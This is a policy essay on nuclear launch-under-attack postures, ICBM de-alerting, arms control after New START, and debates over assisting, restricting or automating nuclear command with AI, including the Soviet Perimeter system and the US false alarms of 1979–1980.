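William Perry, a former defence secretary, has called for eliminating the ICBMs. His critics point out that the United States would then rely heavily on submarines, because bombers are rarely on alert. Only some of the submarines are at sea on an ordinary day. This reliance would be a bigger problem if an adversary learned to track submarines, although the United States could send more of them to sea as a crisis developed. Chambers and colleagues recommend planning and practising more survivable postures of this kind. Winnefeld wants to keep the ICBMs because they can respond fastest, and in case a technical fault disables the other missiles or their warheads.

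Another argument for the silos is that they act as a "nuclear sponge," absorbing warheads an enemy might otherwise use elsewhere. Opponents of ICBMs object that this draws an enormous attack onto American soil. The argument also fits poorly with launching before impact. Silos attract warheads only if the attacker expects to find missiles in them, while launch under attack deters by making the attacker doubt that the missiles will still be there. Somebody who values ICBMs as a sponge could keep them and still give up the early launch.

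Steve Fetter used that phrase in the title of a 2019 article that argued for extending the life of the Minuteman III instead of building a new missile. In *Forced Into the Right Decision?*, Fetter (2026) reports that the estimated cost of acquiring the Sentinel, the Minuteman's replacement, rose from $78 billion in 2020 to $141 billion in 2025. Part of the increase is for silos and other infrastructure that an extended Minuteman would also have needed, but Fetter still has little doubt that extending it through the 2030s would have been much cheaper.

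### The race to re-alert

The main objection to de-alerting is that countries could race to re-arm their missiles in a crisis. Suppose two countries each need 24 hours to make their ICBMs ready. If one starts and the other notices and follows six hours later, the first will have working missiles for six hours while its rival's are still disabled. Each country therefore has a reason to start early, and each may take the other's precautions as preparation for an attack. The Department of Defense similarly warned in 2022 that further de-alerting of ICBMs could give adversaries more incentive to attack, or to raise their readiness as a form of pressure.

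The danger of the race depends on what the winner could gain. If each side has submarines at sea that can retaliate, destroying the other's disabled ICBMs would not prevent devastating retaliation. The objection is much stronger against disabling the submarines too, since a country might then have no ready weapons that could survive an attack. De-alerting only the ICBMs would avoid the worst of this danger, but a country could still launch its submarine missiles on a false warning.

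De-alerting would also be easiest to verify for ICBMs, where the race to re-alert matters least if the submarines stay ready. Satellites or inspectors could check a barrier on top of a silo, and storing warheads separately would allow regular inspection. A changed switch inside a missile is much harder to check, and monitoring submarines closely would undermine the concealment that protects them.

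The one large precedent for taking nuclear forces off alert came in 1991, when George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev stood down their strategic bombers and put the weapons into storage without first negotiating a treaty. But bombers take longer than missiles to reach their targets, and their crews can be recalled on the way, so the episode is weak evidence about how ICBMs would fare in a crisis.

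### The facts in dispute

Huessy's record of false alarms is reassuring about the American president but does not cover Russia. Kimball recounts that in 1995 a research rocket launched off Norway looked on Russian radars like the start of an American attack, and that President Boris Yeltsin said he had activated his nuclear command system in response. In the United States, a false report of 2,200 Soviet missiles reached national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, who was a minute away from calling President Carter. That is compatible with Huessy's claim that no missile attack conference took place. The incident could show that the safeguards worked or that they nearly failed, depending on what would have happened in the next few minutes.

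Huessy also states that two kinds of sensor must confirm any attack, but that rule binds the warning staff and not the president.

The two sides also differ on whether command would survive a first strike. Winnefeld warns that even a small nuclear attack could threaten the command system, while the Department of Defense describes forces that can absorb an attack and still respond. Chambers and colleagues consider it unlikely that a president would face pressure to launch forces before losing them, but they make the survival of forces and command links one of their three main recommendations. If a successor could reliably take over, riding out the attack would be enough. The more doubtful that is, the more valuable an order given before impact becomes, and the choice is then between ordering an immediate launch and ordering a delayed one.

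Leaders are formally free to wait, but the hardest thing to know is whether they would feel free to. An analysis published by the Arms Control Association warns that a president can become hostage to the launch protocol. Falcone and colleagues explain that the option to launch before the warheads land could create pressure even if nobody recommends using it, because letting the deadline pass is also a decision, and the president would have to answer for it if the attack proved real. Chambers and colleagues seem aware of this pressure, since they say emergency calls should not be structured in a way that pushes the president to decide.

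No president has faced the choice. Huessy relies on what former commanders told him they would do, but the president would make the decision. The exercises Winnefeld watched are more direct evidence, though they cannot reproduce the fear of a real attack.

### Policy after New START

American policy on launching before impact has changed little in recent years. In the Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024), the Biden administration kept the ICBMs on day-to-day alert, repeated that a credible response did not depend on launch under attack, and told the department to keep working to reduce any pressure to launch during an attack. The department has therefore accepted part of the critics' argument while keeping the option to launch under attack.

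The Trump administration chose to conduct a less formal nuclear strategy review. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026), officials in August described plans for more limited nuclear options in regional wars and less emphasis on "damage limitation", the ability to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before they can be used. Gulf News' *Pentagon official warns of regional nuclear war* (2026) reports that Elbridge Colby, the under secretary of defense leading the review, considers a regional nuclear war a greater danger than a surprise mass strike.

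The Arms Control Association argues that damage limitation encourages Russia and China to fire sooner in a crisis, before American weapons can destroy theirs. The change in targeting might give their leaders more reason to wait by reducing damage limitation. But the association also thinks that adding tactical options would make nuclear war more likely, which could offset the benefit.

The United States is investing in another generation of ICBMs. On 17 November 2026, the Air Force tested a Minuteman III, a missile that has served for more than five decades (Cook, 2026, *US tests nuclear-capable missile before Trump, Xi, Putin summit*). A new decision on the Sentinel programme was due by the end of 2026 (Losey, 2026, *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile*), and the Air Force may buy land for 120 new silos (Hadley, 2026, *Air Force May Buy Land for 120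 New Sentinel ICBM Silos*).

According to Kimball, Russia also keeps the option to retaliate before confirming a nuclear explosion on its territory. Neither country has promised the other that it would give up this option.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. It capped the number of weapons, not how fast either side could launch them, but its end could still affect the pressure to launch. An attacker that aims two warheads at each of 400 silos uses 800 warheads to destroy 400 if every missile carries one, or 1,200 if every missile carries three. The Department of Defense has kept its ICBMs at one warhead each partly to make them less tempting targets, but it can add warheads to some of them, and no treaty now limits the total.

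Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, described a reported handshake agreement to do nothing drastic for six months while the two governments talked. When the six months were up, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits temporarily, but that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. In October, Putin blamed the United States for leaving the arms control agreements, according to RIA Novosti's *Россия не вышла из соглашения по сдерживанию гонки вооружений, заявил Путин* (2026).

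The presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement contained no steps to limit arsenals or manage those risks, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The statement also set no timetable, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin said it had no ambitious goals.

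## Assist, restrict or automate: three positions on machines in nuclear command

Computers already sort satellite data and transmit launch orders, and governments now have to decide how much more machines should do. One group of specialists wants machines, including artificial intelligence (AI), to help people judge a warning. Another wants to restrict them, because speed and complexity can leave a leader with less real choice even when a person gives the final approval. A third, much smaller group thinks warning times may become so short that a machine will have to order the retaliation.

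*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) reports that a web search in February 2025 found several hundred works on the subject published since 2022, most of them negative about using AI in nuclear operations, strategy or command. The count left out articles by the US military or about its views, so it is weak evidence of what the people who run the systems think.

### Machines as aids

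Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, make a careful case for machines as aids. They distinguish rule-based systems, which follow human-written if-then instructions, from machine-learning systems, which find patterns in data. Armed forces have used rule-based systems in nuclear operations for decades, and these work well in predictable settings but badly in new ones. In 2019, Horowitz and his colleagues considered machine-learning systems too easy to fool to run nuclear operations without human control. But they thought better automation could help operators sort large amounts of sensor data, recognise false cues and get orders through jamming, all of which would leave leaders more time.

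A president can get more time to decide if deliberation starts sooner or ends later. Faster analysis of the sensor data lets it start sooner, which by the earlier arithmetic gains at most three minutes. Faster handling of the order lets it end later. In Blair's timeline, sending and authenticating the order takes five minutes. If automation cut that to two, the president would have ten minutes to deliberate instead of seven. Minutes added at the end would also be more useful, because the radar data would have arrived by then. A president who waited for radar confirmation would have five to ten minutes left instead of two to seven.

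But a mistaken order would also travel faster. Horowitz and colleagues point out that cutting steps from the launch process may remove safeguards as well as delay.

The wording of an alert can also affect how an analyst responds. Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, imagine software that detects a missile being fuelled. It could report "fueling", which is what it has observed, or "preparing to launch", which is a conclusion. An analyst who reads the first is more likely to look for further information. But the analyst must then interpret the observation, so a well-designed aid would save less time.

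In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Robert Peters (2026) of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, proposes a different use of AI, in models that estimate how an adversary would react to American moves. In his example, the United States considers destroying a Chinese naval base on Hainan with conventional weapons. The model estimates a 68 percent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases, a 20 percent chance of no response, a 10 percent chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2 percent chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat the result as one input among several, and people would still decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

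This would help a government avoid a nuclear crisis, but it would do little for a president with seven minutes to judge a warning. The percentages would also be very hard to check. A weather forecaster who gives a 2 percent chance of rain can compare hundreds of forecasts with what happened, but there is no record of nuclear strikes on Hawaii to compare predictions with. Peters says it would be irresponsible not to use the models if they predict better than people do, but there is no obvious way to find out whether they do.

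The Soviet Union tried a cruder version, a KGB computer program called VRYAN that tracked the balance of Soviet and American power and was supposed to show leaders when they would need to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to submit information that matched their leaders' fears, and Horowitz and colleagues describe how the program's results then reinforced those fears during the war scare of 1983. A modern model could handle far more data, but it would have the same weakness if the people supplying the data shared their leaders' assumptions.

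Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, say that nuclear uses of AI at the Pentagon are at present "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although the department is still working on AI to protect nuclear command networks from cyberattack.

### Why others want restrictions

Isabelle Williams argues in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) that keeping a human in the loop is important but not enough. AI is also entering intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support, which all affect how leaders interpret a warning. Williams doubts that leaders have meaningful control if their assessment comes from AI, or if events move so fast that they have to rely on AI to keep up.

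Part of the concern, Williams writes, is that the people who build advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators and policymakers do not understand advanced AI. Past safety reviews could assume that a system would behave largely as its designers intended and that engineers could test it adequately, but both assumptions may be false for AI. Williams wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out fail-safe reviews, which are independent, periodic checks for ways that weapons could be used by accident or without authorization.

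Agahi adds that detecting a launch is easier than judging whether it is a threat. That judgement depends on the political and military situation, which software may not take into account. An officer who knows that a neighbour has announced a missile test, or that relations are calm, can weigh that against the sensor data. A leader who receives only the software's conclusion may not learn what it left out.

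The least familiar risk comes from two rival systems reacting to each other. Horowitz and colleagues note that a country getting ready to launch under attack can look much like one preparing to strike first. Suppose each side's software recommends a higher alert whenever the other side raises its own. If staff take 20 minutes to review each recommendation, five rounds take 100 minutes, which leaves time for a telephone call between the capitals. If the software responds in one minute and an officer approves in another, five rounds take ten minutes, even though a person still approves every step.

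In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz explains that countries may also fear losing an AI-driven conventional war too quickly to make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. They might then adopt launch on warning, or pre-delegation, giving subordinates or machines authority in advance to fire under stated conditions.

The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* proposes talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that lead toward nuclear escalation. It also urges governments to move away from postures that call for prompt retaliation. That shift would reduce the need for AI, because saving three minutes with faster software matters much less if a president does not have to launch before impact.

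Restriction also carries risk. Horowitz describes a "trust gap", a period in which people trust a technology less than its performance justifies. If better software could expose a false warning sooner, a military that refused to use it would be accepting a risk it could reduce.

The first two positions overlap considerably. Depp and Scharre want AI in early warning, but also want the United States to promise never to build a system that launches by itself. General Anthony Cotton, as head of STRATCOM, told a 2024 conference that AI could improve decisions. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*, Cotton also called for research into the cascading risks and unintended pathways that AI might create. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired general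 who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, sees growing international agreement that AI must never replace human judgement in launching nuclear weapons. The two camps disagree mainly about whether to adopt useful tools and write rules alongside them, or to understand the risks first.

### The case for an automatic response

The American deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin rejected that consensus in *America Needs a Dead Hand* (2019). They argued that stealthy cruise missiles, hypersonic weapons and other new Russian and Chinese systems were causing "attack-time compression". In their view, a president with six minutes at most might be unable to detect an attack, decide on a response and direct the forces before the command system failed, and deterrence would weaken if an enemy believed this.

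They considered four ways out:

- Build forces that can absorb a surprise attack, for example by putting ICBMs on roads and railways instead of in silos.
- Improve intelligence about an enemy's preparations, and strike first when an attack appears imminent.
- Place missiles close to the adversary, so that it faces equally short warning and has a reason to negotiate.
- Build a command system based on AI, which would detect an attack, choose among responses that the president had approved beforehand, and direct the forces.

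Lowther and McGiffin admitted each option had serious drawbacks and that AI "is no panacea". They said they cared less about which option the United States chose than about whether it dealt with shrinking decision time. After a hostile reception, Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, complained that critics had attacked a straw man. He expected competition to change the sequence from "detect-decide-direct" to "decide-detect-direct", with the president choosing before any attack occurred. He also objected that critics demanded perfection from AI but not from people, who make mistakes under stress and follow the group. He argued that safety has come from several layers of protection and that an AI system would need layers too.

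Lowther and McGiffin (2024), in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, described the system in more detail. In peacetime, a newly elected president would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warning data faster and show the president which of these responses best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, it would detect the incoming weapons, match them to the closest scenario and authorise the response itself. The president could switch to automatic mode during a crisis and tell the adversary about the switch.

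The peacetime planning is useful even without the machine. Carter found the handbook of options too complicated in his 1977 rehearsal, and a president who had already thought through the choices would spend less of a seven-minute window trying to understand them.

To guard against error, several algorithms of different design would have to agree before the system passed on an assessment, and a person would step in if they did not. As with the two kinds of sensor, this works only to the extent that the algorithms fail independently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of three algorithms gives a false report once in 1,000 occasions. If their errors were independent, all three would be wrong together once in a billion. If one error in 100 came from a shared cause, such as the same faulty sensor or the same simulated training data, they would be wrong together about once in 100,000. Depp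 and Scharre suggest a similar precaution for AI that only advises people, with the algorithms trained on different data.

The argument from new weapons also has a gap. Tracy and Wright's model showed that satellites can still give early warning of hypersonic gliders over long distances. Stealthy cruise missiles are a better example of shrinking decision time, since they might arrive unnoticed. But an automatic system can respond only to what the sensors detect, so it would help against an attack detected late but not against one that nobody detected until it landed. For that case, the first of the four options, forces that can survive the attack, is the one that works, and Depp and Scharre recommend it in place of a dead hand.

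### How Perimeter works

The name "dead hand" comes from a Soviet system called Perimeter, built in the 1980s to make sure that the country could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. According to the accounts that Horowitz and colleagues collected, it works in five steps:

1. Leaders switch the system on during a crisis.
2. Sensors look for the light, radiation, ground tremors and air pressure of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
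3. If they register an explosion, the system checks for communications from the General Staff, the country's military command.
4. If no order to halt arrives within a set time, somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, the system transfers launch authority to duty officers in an underground bunker.
5. Those officers launch communication rockets, which fly over the country and transmit launch codes to the missile silos.

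In this account, Perimeter is a form of pre-delegation. The machine controls when authority passes, but people still have to fire. That keeps a human in the loop by the usual definition, though the people are relatively junior and cut off from their superiors.

Almost every part of this is uncertain, because the evidence is mainly interviews with former Soviet officials. In the early 1990s, two of them said that the system had gone into operation, while two others said that the Soviet Union had considered or designed such a system but rejected it. Horowitz and colleagues note that the denials may refer to a fully automatic version. If so, the accounts are compatible, because the Soviet Union could have rejected a machine that fired by itself and built one that handed the decision to a crew.

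The sources also disagree about the waiting period. Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Strategic Rocket Forces who worked on Perimeter, told the American journalist Nicholas Thompson that authority would pass to the bunker immediately if the line to the General Staff went dead. If the line still worked, the system would wait 15 minutes to an hour and, if no further signs of attack appeared, switch itself off on the assumption that somebody was alive to give orders. The difference matters in an accident because, on Yarynich's account, an explosion that also cut communications would leave no time to repair them before authority passed to the bunker.

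Sources disagree even on the size of the crew. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, summarised Thompson's 2009 article as describing a single man with a launch button, while the historian David Hoffman describes three duty officers. Lowther and McGiffin mention no crew and say that a loss of contact with the leadership leads to the launch of the communication rockets, which would make the system considerably more automatic.

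Perimeter probably still exists. Russian officials called it combat ready in 2011 and said in 2018 that it had been improved, according to Depp and Scharre. In ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, Thompson said it was in place but on lower alert than during the Cold War.

### How a guaranteed response can buy time

Yarynich thought Perimeter made a mistaken launch less likely. "We remove unique responsibility from high politicians and the military," he told Thompson in *Russians had an actual Doomsday Machine*. With Perimeter on, a Soviet leader who received an unclear warning could wait to see whether the attack was real, rather than fire at once for fear of dying before anyone could retaliate.

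The earlier threshold for launching immediately, C / (C + G), shows the effect. C is the harm from a mistaken launch, and G is the harm from waiting during a real attack. For an American president with submarines at sea and a successor who can take over, G is fairly small. For a leader who expects to die along with everyone else who can give the order, G is large, because waiting could mean no retaliation at all. Suppose that C is 1,000 and G is 250. The leader should then launch if more than 80 percent sure that the attack is real. If Perimeter guarantees most of the retaliation and reduces G to 1, the leader should wait until more than 99.9 percent sure. These numbers are invented, but any system that makes waiting safer raises the threshold.

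If Perimeter was meant to reassure Soviet leaders, that would also explain why the Soviet Union kept it secret, since a system cannot deter an enemy that does not know about it.

Perimeter also creates a new way for a war to start by accident. It appears to require two separate signs of an attack, an explosion and silence from the leadership, but one event could produce both. An accidental or terrorist nuclear explosion in Moscow could set off the sensors and destroy the General Staff's communications at the same time. The crew in the bunker would then have strong evidence of a disaster but little to show who had caused it. Perimeter makes the world safer only if it prevents more hasty launches by leaders than it causes mistaken launches by crews. Nobody outside Russia has the information to compare the two, and people inside Russia may not have it either.

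Lowther and McGiffin say that their system would serve a similar purpose to Perimeter, which they accept may have let Soviet leaders ride out a first strike. Their automatic mode would give up this main benefit, because it responds to incoming weapons that sensors have detected, while Perimeter waits for nuclear explosions. It would therefore fire on a warning, and a false one would leave the president no time unless somebody managed to switch the system back. In manual mode, the president would get faster information but no guarantee of retaliation.

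Winnefeld's delayed order offers much the same reassurance as Perimeter with less automation, but only if the president lives long enough to give it. A country considering a dead hand in case its leader dies before giving such an order has to ask whether it could protect the leader's successors and its communications instead.

### Automation as a threat

Some strategists think automatic launch could also make a nuclear threat more believable. Threatening a country that can retaliate is hard to do convincingly, because carrying out the threat would be suicidal. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such confrontations to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car wins, because the other driver knows that the only way to avoid a crash is to swerve. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025)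 argue in *Out of the Loop* that a leader could do the same by handing the launch decision to a computer, which would carry out the threat even if doing so had become irrational.

The tactic depends on the other side seeing that the wheel is gone, but automation in software is hard to prove. A government would be very unlikely to let its enemy inspect the code, since that might reveal a weakness. Horowitz and colleagues compare a leader who automates and cannot prove it to a driver who has torn out the steering wheel but cannot throw it out of the window. Such a leader has given up control and gained nothing. A leader would also be tempted to bluff, since claiming to have such a system is cheaper and safer than building one.

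The two arguments for a dead hand also conflict. Perimeter gives leaders more time only if they can still stop it when a warning proves false, but a commitment to retaliate is most convincing when they cannot stop it. A reliable off switch makes an automatic system safer and therefore less frightening to an adversary.

### What British legislators and the public made of it

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the commitment argument in three survey experiments in the United Kingdom. They registered their predictions in advance, which prevents researchers from choosing a hypothesis to fit the results.

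Every participant read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin publicly warns NATO not to launch missiles or send strike aircraft against Russian forces there, but he doesn't mention nuclear weapons. Participants then read one of two versions of an explicit threat that Russia will immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in the UK and other European countries if NATO does either. In the human-controlled version, Putin has ordered his forces to launch if that happens. In the automated version, Russian AI will launch the weapon if early-warning systems detect the missiles or aircraft. British and American intelligence confirm the threat in both versions, and in the automated version they also confirm that the system is on.

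The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 members of the public, about half of whom read each version. Both versions stated outright who would make the final decision, Putin or a computer. The second, in February 2024, had about 1,060 people and left those sentences out, which made the two versions more alike. The third, in October 2024, used the second experiment's wording with 117 members of Parliament (MPs). Because there were so few MPs, each read both versions, in random order.

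In the first experiment, when the threat was made explicit, the share of people who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line rose from 35 to 56 percent, and support for crossing it fell from 54 to 45 percent. The added effect of automation was less consistent.

| Automated threat compared with a human-controlled one | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
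| Belief that Russia would carry it out | About 12 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Willingness to back down | Higher | No significant difference | About 9 points higher |
| Belief that Russia would use a weapon by accident | About 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

In the first experiment, 20 percent of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed crossing Russia's line, against 10.9 percent of those who read about the human-controlled one. In theory, automation makes a threat more believable, and people back down because they believe it. Only the first experiment, which had the strongest wording, found both effects. In the second, people found the automated threat more believable but were not significantly more willing to back down. The MPs were more willing to back down but did not find the automated threat more believable. They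 put the chance of a nuclear strike at about 39 percent in either case.

Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for the MPs' responses. The MPs may have given the same best estimate for both threats but felt less sure of it for the automated one, since nobody can bargain with a computer, and preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse to offer voters for backing down. The experiment does not show which explanation is right. The effect is also small in absolute terms, since nine percent of 117 is ten or eleven people.

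Members of the public were much more likely to expect a mistaken launch when a computer was in charge. The MPs put the risk at 26 percent with human control and 28 percent with automation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that legislators may have more faith in the testing a government would do first. The study's design may explain some of the gap between the public and the MPs, because the MPs answered about both versions and may have wanted to appear consistent. If the gap is real, it is worrying, because fear of an accident is one of the main reasons for a government not to automate, and the people closer to power seem to feel it less.

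The experiments also did not test the hardest part of the tactic, convincing a real government that the threat is not a bluff, because they stated that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) acknowledge this in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* and call the changes in opinion "meaningful but modest". They argue that a threat can still work if the target thinks there is a reasonable chance that the system exists. Their scenario involves a threat in support of an invasion, so it does not directly test Lowther and McGiffin's claim that an American dead hand would deter a nuclear attack.

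### Who would be tempted

Most leaders dislike giving up control over nuclear weapons, which is a strong reason to expect few dead hands. Horowitz thinks the exceptions will be countries that doubt their forces could survive a first strike. The Soviet Union built Perimeter for that reason. Horowitz names North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as countries that might find automation more attractive today. In 2019, Horowitz and colleagues reported that Chinese officials worried more about missing a real attack than about a false alarm, and that China was investing in AI partly to detect an attack sooner.

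This gives the United States a reason to care how secure its rivals feel. Schwartz and Horowitz recommend that nuclear-armed states strengthen their ability to retaliate, so that they have less need for automation. But if a country also improves its ability to destroy a rival's weapons, the rival may conclude that it needs a dead hand. Schwartz and Horowitz also suggest threatening sanctions against any state that builds an automatic launch system. They suggest a binding agreement not to build one too, though they concede that verifying compliance might be impossible. They want NATO to rehearse its response to an automated threat before it receives one.

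## What happened in the known false alarms

The argument over machines in nuclear command depends partly on how people responded to past false alarms. Declassified memos, many written within days, document the American cases of 1979 and 1980 almost minute by minute. The Soviet and Russian evidence is much thinner, so Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, had to rely mostly on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories.

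Four American warnings in this period each led to a threat assessment conference, the middle level of emergency call. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, traced them to four causes: a radar's report of a missile, simulated data in a computer, a real Soviet exercise and a faulty chip.

### The Mount Hebo radar, 3 October 1979

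The radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, one of three on the West Coast, reported a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off the Oregon coast. At four in the morning, the Pentagon's command centre added Colonel William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, to a threat assessment conference.

In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) described hearing NORAD repeat "we have high confidence in the system" and wondering how to use the remaining four or five minutes. Under the rule described earlier, high confidence in an attack required more than one type of sensor. NORAD may have meant only that the radar was working properly, but a listener with so little time could easily miss the difference.

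The duty officer should technically have moved to a "NUCFLASH" conference, which would have brought in Brzezinski, the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The officer considered it, but no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Odom did not record how long the call lasted or any movement of forces. He told Brzezinski that the White House could have put the president on the line instantly, but that the data would have been too uncertain for a confident decision.

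Hart and Goldwater blamed a rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit. Congress's audit office, the GAO, gave the same cause in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). But two days after the alarm, Odom's *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* (1979) reported that further investigation had made a falling space object look less likely. The radar's software should have recognised one, and nobody had found a malfunction. Later investigators may have settled the question, but neither published report explains how. The rocket body is at least a plausible cause, because another radar had made the same mistake a few weeks earlier.

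### Test data on the live screens, 9 November 1979

Five weeks later, NORAD's screens showed a full-scale Soviet attack. According to the National Security Archive, they showed 1,400 ballistic missiles, more than 200 of which appeared to come from submarines.

According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), technicians were testing NORAD's computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulated data somehow crossed into the live warning display. This corrects the popular account that somebody loaded the wrong training tape. NORAD's commander later said that nobody could reproduce the failure.

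The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference. Ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) reports that ICBM crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes, and Kimball also describes a full alert of bombers and missiles. But Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote to Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and that nobody ordered a higher alert for any nuclear forces. Odom forwarded Brown's report to Brzezinski in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Brown had a motive to reassure the president, but his secret report, written within two weeks of the alarm, is better evidence than accounts published decades later.

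The pattern of the attack gave no reason for doubt. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, explains that the simulation was designed to resemble an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and ICBMs. But the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. Strategic Air Command (SAC) and the Pentagon received some of the sensor data without going through NORAD's computers, so their staff noticed in less than a minute that the data did not match the apparent attack. NORAD's staff began to see inconsistencies at about the same time.

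A formal conclusion took longer. Brown put it at less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that the data ran for three minutes and that NORAD, eight minutes after the data first appeared, assessed that no attack was under way. A National Security Archive headline says NORAD concluded after those eight minutes that an attack *was* under way, but it probably omits the word "no" by mistake, since Brown's account supports the foundation's.

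Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote privately to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The administration replied that the complaint was "inaccurate and unacceptable". It also told NATO allies that the fighters had taken off because of an earlier alert, but the National Security Archive notes that no such alert had occurred.

### Soviet missiles near the Kuril Islands, March 1980

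The next alarm involved real missiles. On the night of 14 March, Washington time, American sensors detected launches from the Kuril Islands, between Japan and the Kamchatka peninsula. Hart and Goldwater count four submarine-launched missiles, fired for training. Odom (1980) mentions only two in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*.

Early in a missile's flight, its direction and path fit many possible landing points, which together form its "threat fan". One missile's fan covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. SAC changed its readiness at 9:30 p.m. Two minutes later, NORAD and the Pentagon opened a threat assessment conference, and the president's airborne command post began to roll. The conference ended after five minutes, when the staff established that the missiles' impact area was in Kamchatka.

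Because the launch was real, a second sensor could not have exposed this error by failing to detect it. The staff needed a better estimate of where the missiles were going, and they got it by tracking them for longer. Odom thought the conference might have been avoidable but that calling it had been prudent. Such judgements were routine. In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) told Carter that the Soviet Union made 50 to 60 test launches a year and that duty officers quickly dismissed most of them.

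### The failed chip, June 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the missile counts would go. In May and June 1980, according to the official investigation, a failing 46-cent chip randomly replaced some zeros with 2s. The command posts saw different numbers at different times. NORAD's own screens got their data by another route, so they showed no attack, and NORAD could not see what it was sending out.

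The fault first appeared on 28 May. According to Brown's report to Carter, *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980), SAC's screens showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and those at the alternate command centre in Maryland showed 9,000 for about as long. The numbers vanished before anyone reacted, and NORAD began investigating.

They returned shortly before 2:30 in the morning on 3 June. Captain Victor Budura's NORAD chronology, Budura (1980), in *3/6 June False Indications*, together with Brown's report and the senators' account, gives roughly this sequence, counted from the first false display:

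- Minute 0: SAC's screens show two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. SAC calls NORAD, which has no sign of a launch.
- Minute 2: SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The screens soon clear, and the crews shut the engines down but stay on board.
- Minute 6: SAC's screens show 2,020 ICBMs.
- Minute 12: the Pentagon's screens show 200 submarine-launched missiles.
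- Minute 14: the Pentagon opens a missile display conference. Soon its screens show 220 ICBMs, all of which have supposedly landed already.
- Minute 15: NORAD judges the information false.
- Minute 24: the Pentagon opens a threat assessment conference.
- Minute 26: the airborne command post of Pacific Command takes off.
- Minute 28: NORAD issues a formal "no".
- Minute 32: the conference ends, and SAC ends its alert a minute later.

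The president's airborne command post also taxied into position for take-off, according to a fact sheet that Carter read and the National Security Archive published.

Hart and Goldwater found that every command post had decided within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack, and the command posts were seeing different things. Yet the incident lasted longer than an ICBM's flight. The senators explained that the threat assessment conference was called late in the incident to end it and make sure everybody knew there was no threat. As a side effect, the Pacific plane took off, because that was part of the standard response to such a conference.

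On 6 June, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to try to reproduce the error, and it recurred. SAC's screens showed 2,000 ICBMs, the Pentagon's showed six missiles and the alternate centre's showed 2,020. SAC again ordered its crews to start their engines, although it had learned three days earlier that the system produced false numbers. The Pentagon opened a missile display conference after two minutes, NORAD reported no attack about 90 seconds later, and the conference ended at minute four. SAC did not end its own alert until minute 17. GAO lists the event as another threat assessment conference, but the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, shows that it stayed below that level.

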